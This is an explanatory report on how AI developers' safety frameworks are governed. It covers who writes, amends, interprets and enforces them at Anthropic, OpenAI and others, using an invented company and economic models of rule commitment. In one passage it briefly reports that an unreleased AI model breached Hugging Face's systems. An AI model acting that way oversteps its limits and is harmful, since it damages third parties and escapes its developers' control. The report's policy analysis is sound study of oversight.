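# When the Same Executives Write, Amend and Apply an AI Developer's Safety Policy

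## What does it mean for the same executives to write, amend and apply a safety policy?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which abilities in a model would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks mostly address very large harms. OpenAI's, for instance, covers only harms on the order of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

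Most frameworks pair a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, with the safeguards a company must have once a model reaches it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the High threshold for cyberattacks by automating a whole attack against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have protections against misuse, such as monitoring that blocks harmful requests, and security controls that make the model hard to steal. The threshold is defined in words, and test scores inform the decision that a model has reached it, but OpenAI also relies on what it calls "holistic judgment", so some person or group has to decide.

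Nearly all of these documents began as voluntary. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, but no law then required them to, and companies could rewrite their own. Anthropic still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework", and both Anthropic and OpenAI call their texts living documents. METR found provisions for updating the text in all twelve frameworks and conditions for halting a release in nine. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research institute GovAI, names laws in California, New York and the European Union that have since used the frameworks as a foundation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers listed topics, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

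### The powers over a framework

Larkfield, an invented company, trains AI models and sells access to them. Its safety framework has a cyberattack threshold, which a model crosses when it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Under the framework, Larkfield will not release a model above the threshold until the company meets its Security Standard, a list of twenty protections against theft of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. Larkfield's newest model crosses the threshold, but the company has finished only fourteen of the twenty protections, and the head of security expects the other six to take six months. The chief executive decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company has met the standard. She also proposes changes to the framework, which the board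 of directors accepts or refuses.

When Larkfield's executives wrote the framework two years ago, they did not know which model would cross the threshold or how far behind the security work would be when it did. Amending the framework is the same kind of work, except that by the time anybody wants to change the rule, they usually know which model it is delaying.

Interpreting a safety policy means deciding what its words cover, such as whether "release" includes a trial with forty selected customers, or whether a model "can" break into a network if it succeeds in three attempts out of ten. Judging compliance means establishing the facts, for example that the model succeeded three times and that six protections are missing. These powers are separate on paper but merge in meetings, because an executive who declares three successes out of ten to be enough is interpreting the rule and applying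 it at once. Anthropic gives both powers to a single officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

Enforcing means acting on the judgement, by delaying a release or stopping a training run, and it can be expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet Critical, the cyber threshold above High. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, and a hold on the largest planned run. An officer who can judge but cannot enforce can only advise.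 At Larkfield, the chief executive can both judge and enforce.

The power to amend a policy consists of the power to propose changes and the power to approve them, and a company can give these to different people. The split matters because whoever proposes decides what the others vote on. Suppose Larkfield's directors would most like to release the new model in two months, with the three most important of the missing protections in place. Their second choice is to release it now under extra monitoring, and their last is the six-month wait that the present rule requires. If only the chief executive can propose changes, and she proposes releasing now with monitoring, the directors will approve it, although it is their second choice, because rejecting it would leave them with the six-month wait. She can also block a stricter rule by never proposing one.

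The board's approval power still matters a good deal, because the chief executive can't change the policy without its vote. Directors who can dismiss her can also usually get her to propose a change, if they know enough to ask for it. But she has the test results and the security team's reports, and the directors mostly see what she brings them. Real companies do write down the proposal and approval steps separately. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers the company's legal duties, names seven offices and groups that may propose an update and provides for a board committee to see important updates.

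### Five ways to respond to a missed standard

Larkfield's chief executive may not release a model until she meets a standard, which she cannot do for six months. She can comply, breach the rule openly, waive it, reinterpret it or get it amended. All but the first option would give customers the model this month, so those four differ mainly in the record they leave.

| Response | Text of the rule | The model | What an outsider can find |
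|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Stays the same | Waits about six months | A delay, with or without a stated reason |
| Breach openly | Stays the same | Goes out now | The rule, the release, and Larkfield's admission that they conflict |
| Waive | Stays the same | Goes out now | Nothing beyond the release, unless Larkfield publishes the waiver |
| Reinterpret | Stays the same | Goes out now | A rule and a release that appear to agree |
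| Amend | Changes | Goes out now | An old text and a new one, if Larkfield keeps both online |

Compliance depends on how much room the policy's text leaves. An exception with stated conditions is part of the rule, so a company that uses it and meets the conditions has complied. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other developer. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered almost exactly Larkfield's problem. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it would reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels" until it could. Larkfield's framework has no such exception, so Larkfield can comply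 only by waiting.

A company that waits gets little public credit, since release dates slip for many reasons. Outsiders learn that a safety rule caused a delay only if the developer tells them, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days later, on the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

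An open breach leaves the fullest record of the five. Larkfield releases the model, states that it has not met the standard, and takes the criticism and, where a law obliges it to follow its framework, any legal consequences. Anybody can then compare the promise with the conduct. Small breaches of this sort do become public. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its policy's deadline. If Larkfield instead released the model and let people believe that the standard was in place, its record would look exactly like compliance until an employee talked.

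To waive the rule, the chief executive signs a permission that covers only this model, so the rule still applies to the next one. Unlike a built-in exception, whose conditions are written into the policy, a waiver depends on a person with authority deciding that the rule will not bind this time. In this example, Larkfield's board long ago gave the chief executive a general authority to excuse the company from its internal policies. Without some such grant, her signed waiver would still be a breach of the policy.

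Waivers can mislead outsiders because the published rule stays the same. US securities law has addressed a similar problem. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, required companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, along with any changes to the code and waivers of it. Companies that disclose changes and waivers on their websites must do so within four business days. Investors can therefore tell whether a company changed its rule or excused an executive from it. Larkfield's framework doesn't require the company to publish either changes or waivers.

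The chief executive can reinterpret the policy without permission or a vote. She might decide that "release" means general availability, and that selling access to two hundred large customers is a preview. Or she might decide that the company "meets" a protection once it has funded a plan to build it, which would raise the number of protections met from fourteen to all twenty. Either reading could be sincere, because drafters don't foresee every case and somebody has to decide how the rules apply. She could also read the policy more strictly than people expected, for instance by deciding that giving the model to Larkfield's own three thousand employees counts as a release.

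Outsiders usually cannot see how executives interpret a safety policy, because the interpretation happens in meetings and emails. Anthropic's disclosure of October 2024 is an exception. The company had replaced the test tasks that its policy specified for measuring a model's ability to work on its own, without amending the policy. It later acknowledged that an ambiguity in the text "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update", and it rewrote the passage. The public knows about this interpretation because Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and published the result.

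If Larkfield amends, the chief executive proposes a shorter standard with fourteen protections, the board approves it, and the company publishes the new version on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday. This breaks no rule, because the standard in force on Tuesday permits the release. A company can document such changes very well. Anthropic's (2026) online version log listed eight versions of its policy by May 2026, four of them with a marked-up comparison against the previous text. But a comparison of two texts shows only that the rule changed. To learn whether a particular model would have failed the old rule, a reader also needs to know what the company had concluded about that model and when, and Larkfield does not have to publish that.

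### One set of people, two powers

An amendment can make a safety policy stricter or looser, and Anthropic's log of changes includes both kinds. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees it consults on policy changes, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. But in May 2025 it loosened the policy by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand.

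Some amendments are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. When Anthropic doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, it argued that the shorter interval led to rushed and therefore worse tests, which may well be true. The July 2026 version guaranteed complete risk reports to at least two hundred employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, but it also required the company to disclose when it redacts the public version. A company can also tighten its policy without changing what it does. Larkfield, for example, could require a twenty-first protection that it already has in place.

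Frameworks also need changing for reasons unrelated to convenience. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination (roughly, that models might already have seen the test's contents in training) and built a new version from twenty recent flaws. A framework whose threshold named the old test would have needed an amendment.

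The question is whether the people who judge if a company has met its safety framework should also have the power to propose or approve changes to it. This report calls that arrangement "combined roles". Larkfield is a moderate case because its chief executive judges compliance and proposes changes but does not approve them. The question is separate from whether a company should be free to change its framework at all. It is also separate from whether the thresholds are strict enough, since a company could combine or divide these powers under either a strict or a weak framework.

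The question arises even when everybody is acting in good faith. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive sincerely believes that the six missing protections do little against real thieves. She may be right, and she knows more about the matter than the directors do. But she formed this view while those protections were keeping her model off the market, and she had no particular reason to examine them before. She cannot easily tell how much of her conviction comes from the evidence and how much from wanting to release the model. If her only task were to judge compliance, she would report that the company has finished fourteen of the twenty protections, and somebody else would judge the merits of the other six. That person might know much less about security and might keep a useless rule in force for half a year.

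## Who holds these powers at the largest AI developers?

Anthropic divides the powers much as Larkfield does. Its chief executive and one other officer judge whether the company is following its policy and propose changes to it, and the board of directors votes on those changes. At OpenAI the chief executive decides whether the company is following its policy and whether to change it, and the board can step in afterwards. The other large developers have published much less about who decides what.

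### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its governance section has changed little since version 3.0, a complete rewrite published that February. Under both versions, one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is responsible for carrying out the policy.

Anthropic's list of the RSO's duties, which is not exhaustive, includes proposing updates to the policy, making judgement calls on its interpretation, and approving decisions to develop or release models. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles reports that the company has broken its own rules. One person can therefore draft a rule, decide what it means, decide whether the company has met it, and handle an employee's complaint that it hasn't.

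In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy's governance section does not require the officer to give up other duties, so the person who approves a model's release can also help lead the research that produced it.

The RSO and the chief executive use their powers most visibly on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It sets out how dangerous the company's models are, what protections they have, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Specialists inside the company write the draft, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and release plans that depend on it can go ahead.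 After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decision and the internal comments.

The directors thus learn of an ordinary decision after the executives have made it. They get both the internal criticism and the conclusion, which is more than Larkfield's directors get. The policy gives them no express power to reverse the decision, although a board can always instruct its chief executive. GovAI thinks the Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

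The rule on internal comments has also become looser. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers". In version 3.4, it promises to ask for internal feedback but does not require that reviewers be separate from the drafters. The newer wording lets the drafters use the feedback to improve the report, which may have been Anthropic's only aim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also contains a review of one of its risk assessments by Claude, the company's own model.

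The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. There is no waiting period, so the board could approve a looser rule and the company could publish and rely on it within one day. The policy includes no other procedure for proposing changes, whether by directors, trustees or staff.

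The board's vote covers less than it seems to, because much of the detail is no longer in the policy. Earlier versions listed specific required controls, but Anthropic came to think such lists were too rigid for future models. Its goals for improving security and other protections are now in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with the board and the Trust but has no rule about who approves changes to it. In the introduction to version 3.0 of the policy, the company described these as public goals, not "hard commitments". It does promise to try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it, and each Risk Report must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals.

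Existing protections have a similar status. When a Risk Report describes one, Anthropic will either keep it in place or report noteworthy changes and deviations, generally in a later report. Suppose a report in March describes a control that limits which employees can copy model weights, and in May the executives suspend it for one urgent project. They can do this without a board vote, and the public might read about it in September. This comes close to giving executives a standing power to waive protections and disclose the waiver afterwards. The main restraint is that the company "should make a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from increasing risk significantly.

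### What limits Anthropic's executives

The strongest check applies to arguments about marginal risk, in which a company claims that its models add little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This check is sensible because every developer can make the argument at the same time by pointing to the others, and executives who want to release a model will find it attractive.

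But somebody has to decide whether marginal risk played a major role in a decision. Anthropic must publish extra analysis, such as a comparison of its protections with its competitors', if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies its decision even partly by marginal risk. A decision could therefore rest on marginal risk enough to require this analysis but not enough to require the approvals. The policy does not specify who classifies such cases, and the RSO has general power to interpret it. The directors and trustees would see the finished report and could object to the classification, but only after the executives had made their decision.

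The check is also tied to Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not publish with every release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis. The policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve these interim analyses, even when they rely on marginal risk.

The Trust gained several powers in version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, 2026. It now approves the company's choice of outside reviewers, on which it was previously only consulted. It can also request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. However, the Trust's power over reviewers exists only because the policy provides for it, and the Trust cannot block changes to the policy. The executives could propose to remove that power, and the board could agree after hearing the trustees' objections.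 In practice, the Trust has more influence over the board than this suggests, because it can appoint most of the directors.

An outside organisation that reviews Anthropic's report may not have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their comments, which can include criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and RSO will normally have approved it, so the reviewers can publicly criticise the decision but cannot delay it. Anthropic says it may later require the review to finish before the board and Trust consider the report.

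Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, one is required only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must omit information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that important, so the executives cannot prevent a review by denying that they are. The executives have more control over the first condition, because it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about the model.

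About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures in the policy. This review does not cover whether the decisions were good. The company would pass even if a Risk Report badly underestimated the chance of theft, as long as specialists drafted the report, colleagues commented on it, the chief executive and RSO approved it, and the board and Trust received it.

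Anthropic employees who suspect a breach can report it anonymously. The RSO receives these reports, as must an executive who does not report to the RSO. When a complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company found baseless. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and may also tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets staff ask informally about possible violations before making a report.

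This channel deals well with one problem of combined roles, since an RSO who misreads a rule should not be the only judge of a complaint about it. The governance section has no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive, who shares most of the same powers. An executive who does not report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's governance rules are in Appendix B of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks when it published a companion framework on legal duties in May 2026. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios. Two weeks later, it was still using the existing framework to classify Astra.

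The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes many of the judgments first. According to OpenAI, SAG approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model. It also reads the test results, determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, and then assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for a release.

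SAG's conclusions on safeguards and release are recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without SAG. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it can't hold up a release by being slow or divided.

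Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. Short terms bring in new people, which is OpenAI's stated reason for them, but they also let a chief executive who dislikes a member's advice wait for the term to end instead of dismissing the member. OpenAI also asks SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable advice for any safety committee, but it comes from the people whose plans SAG might disrupt.

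Amendments follow the same path. SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides. SAG can also recommend changes itself after reviewing research on newer kinds of risk. Appendix B does not list who else may propose changes, although OpenAI's companion framework lists who may propose changes to that framework.

Under these rules, Larkfield's chief executive would have two ways to release her model without a board vote. If her advisory group told her the fourteen protections were not enough, she could release the model anyway as a final decision on residual risk. Or she could ask the group to review a shorter list of protections and then adopt that list, whatever the group recommended. The board might object to either, but it would have to act on its own initiative.

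OpenAI's directors oversee this process through the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can see how the process works, review Leadership's decisions and demand information. Under Appendix B, the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI does not restrict this power to releases, and since amendments go through the ordinary decision process, the board can presumably reverse those too.

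Both companies' boards can stop an amendment, but at Anthropic a change fails unless the directors vote for it, while at OpenAI it stands unless they act against it. A board that is undecided, busy or poorly informed therefore blocks the change at Anthropic and lets it through at OpenAI. Reversal is also a weaker safeguard when the decision is to release a model, because the board can withdraw the model after a week but can't undo a cyberattack that somebody carried out with it during that week.

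A board can intervene only if it learns of a problem. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but sets no schedule in Appendix B for reporting to it, whereas Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on suspected breaches. OpenAI's employees may be better placed than the directors to notice that the chief executive has rejected SAG's advice, because they can request a summary of a model's test results and of SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for releasing a model, but not SAG's recommendation.

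The two companies also differ on who must approve decisions based on marginal risk. OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, under the conditions described earlier, without the directors' prior approval. Anthropic needs the consent of both its board and its Trust when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role.

There is also some doubt about whether a team that supplies SAG with evidence still exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reorganising the team would not change any formal power in Appendix B, but it could affect SAG's judgements, which depend on the evidence SAG receives.

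### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

These five companies all published a framework or a draft of one in February 2025. Those early texts mostly covered who approves a model and included little about who may change the rules. Several of the companies have since issued new versions, which may assign the powers differently.

Microsoft's framework was the most specific. The executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision on whether to release a model that had reached a threshold. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviewed updates to the framework before the company adopted them. Microsoft also placed the framework under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight. On paper, these rules separated the person who reviewed changes from the people who approved releases, although the officer could presumably also be one of those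 executives or their delegate.

Google DeepMind gave the judgement to committees. If a model reached one of its critical capability levels, the company would release it generally only after an internal governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council, had approved the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The council also reviewed how the company was carrying out the framework. A committee makes it harder for one person to control the decision, but its members were still employees of the company that wanted to release the model.

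Meta left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Amazon gave its senior leaders a role in reviewing safeguards. xAI's draft described assigning particular risks to owners, who would be responsible for reducing them.

When a framework does not state who can amend it, that power ordinarily belongs to management, under the general supervision of the board. The same executives are therefore likely to write, amend and apply the framework, and outsiders cannot tell which of them to ask about a change. Anthropic's arrangement looks more concentrated than those at developers with such frameworks partly because Anthropic wrote it down.

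### How independent are the boards?

Approval by a board is a weak check if the executives control the board. Anthropic's own arrangement became much easier to examine when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the prospectus gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and lets the Trust appoint a majority of the directors. The shares began trading on November 19.

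Under these terms, public investors have little say over who sits on the board. Shareholders angry about a delayed release cannot vote out the directors who insisted on it, which is an advantage for a safety policy, but they also cannot vote out an executive who loosens the policy to speed up a release. The founders, the directors and the Trust would decide both disputes.

When Kaplan became RSO, both people who could propose amendments, he and chief executive Dario Amodei, were co-founders. The founders now hold most of the general votes. The board is independent of them mainly because the Trust chooses most of its members. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports an appointment from October, and a university scientist probably has less to gain from a quick release than a founder does.

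This independence has gaps. Amodei is a director, and the amendment clause does not bar him from voting on changes he proposes. Like Larkfield's directors, Anthropic's also rely on the executives for most of what they know about a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to embed in the company. These evaluators could give the directors another source of information, but access alone does not give them a vote.

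Nobody yet knows how the structure will behave under pressure from the stock market. The filing shows who can pause a release, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, also expects the pressure for profits to test the company's commitment to its mission. The formal safeguards are fairly good, since the Trust can appoint directors who don't owe their seats to the executives, and any loosening of the policy needs the board's vote. But the vote protects the policy only if those directors are willing to refuse a change that the chief executive says the company needs.

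OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Stokel-Walker recounts how employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode is a reason for caution because it shows that directors can use the strongest power a board has and lose their own seats within days. It was not a test of the safety framework, since an independent review pointed to a breakdown in trust, and one case can't show how another board would fare.

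OpenAI has since made the committee that reviews Altman's decisions more independent of him. He was a member of the Safety and Security Committee when the company formed it in May 2024, and he left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board. OpenAI said then that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, but this power helps only if the committee hears about a concern before the release.

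The table lists the powers as each company has published them. The rows for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta describe their February 2025 texts. Amazon and xAI are missing because their texts from that month assigned the powers only in general terms.

| Developer | Proposes changes | Approves changes | Interprets | Judges compliance | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and RSO | Board, after consulting the Trust | RSO | Chief executive and RSO | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise no express power |
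| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | SAG can recommend changes; no full list | Chief executive or delegate, after SAG's recommendation | SAG, on which models the framework covers | SAG assesses; chief executive or delegate decides | Board |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Internal governance bodies | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews them | Not stated | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Board oversight in general terms |
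| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A leadership team | Not stated |

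## Can a rule bind people who are able to change it?

Executives will keep to a rule only if complying costs them no more than the cheapest way out of it. A safety framework has four ways out, so the rule holds when

cost of complying ≤ the lowest of the costs of breach, waiver, reinterpretation and amendment.

Larkfield's executives face a six-month wait. Suppose the wait would cost them 100, counting lost sales and anything else they mind losing. An open breach would cost 150 in angry customers and legal trouble, and an amendment would cost 20, mostly the work of drafting it and answering critics. The example also assumes that the board approves whatever the executives propose, and it leaves out waivers and reinterpretation for now. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's costs.

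The executives amend the rule because 20 is less than 100. A new law that raised the penalty for breach from 150 to 1,000 would not make the rule more binding, because they would still amend it.

Suppose an independent approver makes the decision instead and refuses 60% of requests. The executives lose 20 by asking, and another 100 by waiting if they are refused. Their average loss from asking is 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 80, which is less than the 100 they lose by waiting without asking. They therefore ask every time, but the rule now holds in 60% of cases instead of none.

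If the approver refused more than 80% of requests, the executives would do better to wait than to ask, so they would stop asking. An outsider who counted refusals would then find none, the same count as if the approver granted every request.

The penalty for breaking the rule starts to matter once someone else must approve changes to it. Suppose the delay would cost 300. If the approver refuses a change and the penalty is 150, the executives would break the rule, because that is cheaper than waiting. If the penalty is 1,000, they would wait.

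The approver can also block only amendments, not loose interpretations. If the executives can read "meets" to include protections that the company has merely funded, and the penalty for that reading is 15 in awkward questions, they will not bother with an amendment. Anthropic's arrangement is open to this, because its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets a text that only the board can amend. The board's vote is a weaker check when the wording leaves more room for interpretation.

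### Why a rule should sometimes give way

Larkfield could forbid amendments altogether. The gains and losses depend on why a rule can be worth keeping when breaking it looks better. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains this with the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there. But once the houses exist, its best option is to build dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. Although it made the best available decision at each point, the result is worse than if it could have bound itself never to protect the houses.

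Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best overall plan accounts for how a later policy affects what people do earlier. A policymaker who decides later ignores that effect because people have already acted.

Something similar may have happened at Larkfield. Its managers could guess two years ago that the executives would amend the framework if security work ran late, so they put off the six hardest protections and worked on products. If they had expected the rule to hold, they might have started early enough that the delay cost 10 instead of 100. Amending may be the best decision this month, even though the problem arose because managers expected an amendment.

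Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on bias, unlike lawyers' long-standing distrust of people who judge their own cause. They assumed that everybody agrees on the goal and that the policymaker considers the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising their result was, since complaints about government are easy to explain when people's goals conflict. The argument does require people to act in advance on what they expect. If nobody at Larkfield or outside it had planned around the rule, changing it now would cause no loss of this kind.

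Central banks have the same problem, and economists have thought hard about exceptions to their rules. In Kydland and Prescott's model, inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. People learn to expect high inflation, so a central bank that always does what looks best at the time ends up with high inflation and no lower unemployment. A fixed target of zero inflation would solve that, but it would also stop the central bank from responding to a recession or a bank run.

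The political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a middle course in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and it keeps the power to override the banker but suffers a loss if it does so. In ordinary times, the loss outweighs the benefit of overriding, so the banker's strict policy stands. When a large shock hits, the government would accept the loss, so the banker gives way just enough that the government no longer gains by overriding. As Lohmann (2003) notes in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, the government never overrides the banker.

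Larkfield could copy this by letting an independent officer judge compliance and grant exceptions, and letting the executives override the officer at a cost of 60. The executives would accept a delay that costs 40 but override one that costs 100. Knowing this, the officer would respond to the costlier delay by allowing the release after a little over three and a half months, when the wait has cost 60. That is safer than an override and an immediate release.

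In *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Mihov and Sibert (2002) doubt that any government could choose the banker's preferences and the cost of overriding as precisely as Lohmann's result requires. Exceptions for emergencies are also hard to define. The UK Treasury may instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could often claim that such circumstances exist.

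The shocks in Lohmann's model hit the whole economy, and the public gains when the banker responds to them. Larkfield, by contrast, may find a delay expensive simply because a competitor has released a similar model, even though the six missing protections are as useful as before. A costly override therefore tests how much the executives want a change, and they may strongly want a bad one.

An approver who judges amendments on their merits can do better. Suppose Larkfield's executives propose ten amendments, three sound and seven unsound, and the approver passes 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. On average, the approver blocks 5.6 unsound amendments and 0.6 sound ones. This is better than letting everything through unless blocking a sound amendment does more than about nine times as much harm as passing an unsound one (5.6 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 9.3).

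That result depends heavily on the mix of proposals. If nine of the ten were sound, the same approver would block 1.8 sound amendments and only 0.8 unsound ones. The approver would then be worth having only if passing an unsound amendment did more than 2.25 times the harm of refusing a sound one. That may well be true when the harm is a stolen model that can attack networks, but it is no longer obvious. People who trust a company's executives and people who don't can therefore disagree about whether an approver is worth having, even if they agree on how good its judgement is.

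An approver of this kind also discourages bad proposals. With the earlier costs, proposing an amendment that the executives know is unsound has an expected cost of 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100, the same as waiting. Proposing a sound one has an expected cost of 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40. The executives may therefore hold back their weakest proposals, provided that they can tell which ones those are.

Making a policy harder to amend can also lead its drafters to promise less. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that governments avoid strong exchange-rate commitments because breaking them is damaging. If Larkfield's executives had known that they could never shorten the list of twenty protections, they might have included only twelve.

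### Who writes the proposal

Larkfield's chief executive can steer the board because only she proposes changes, and how far she can steer it depends on the rule already in force. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this problem in votes on local spending, such as school budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a sum, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level the official does not control, perhaps last year's budget or zero. Romer and Rosenthal proved that the worse this fallback is for the voters, the more spending the official can get them to approve.

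The same logic applies to Larkfield. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, its current framework is at 10, the board would most like 7, and the executives would most like 3. The board prefers whichever option is closer to 7, so it will accept anything down to 4, which is as far from 7 as the current framework is. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) The executives therefore propose 4, and the board accepts it.

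Without an approver, the executives would have chosen 3, so the board's vote has moved the rule by one point. If the directors could also write proposals, they would choose 7. The table shows the results for other starting points.

| Current rule | What the board would accept | What the executives propose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | Only 7 | Nothing | 7 |
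| 5 | 5 to 9 | Nothing | 5 |

If the current rule has a strictness of 10, the result is looser than if it has a strictness of 8. If a company writes a very strict framework, perhaps to impress outsiders, its executives can later get a looser rule than they could have with a moderate one, because the board is more eager to replace it. When the current rule is at 5, the board would like to tighten it, but the executives don't propose a change.

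Real directors can bargain better than voters in a referendum. They can refuse 4 and say they would pass 6, and their power to dismiss the chief executive strengthens their position. The model is most accurate when time is short, such as when a release is a week away and the board has only one draft to consider.

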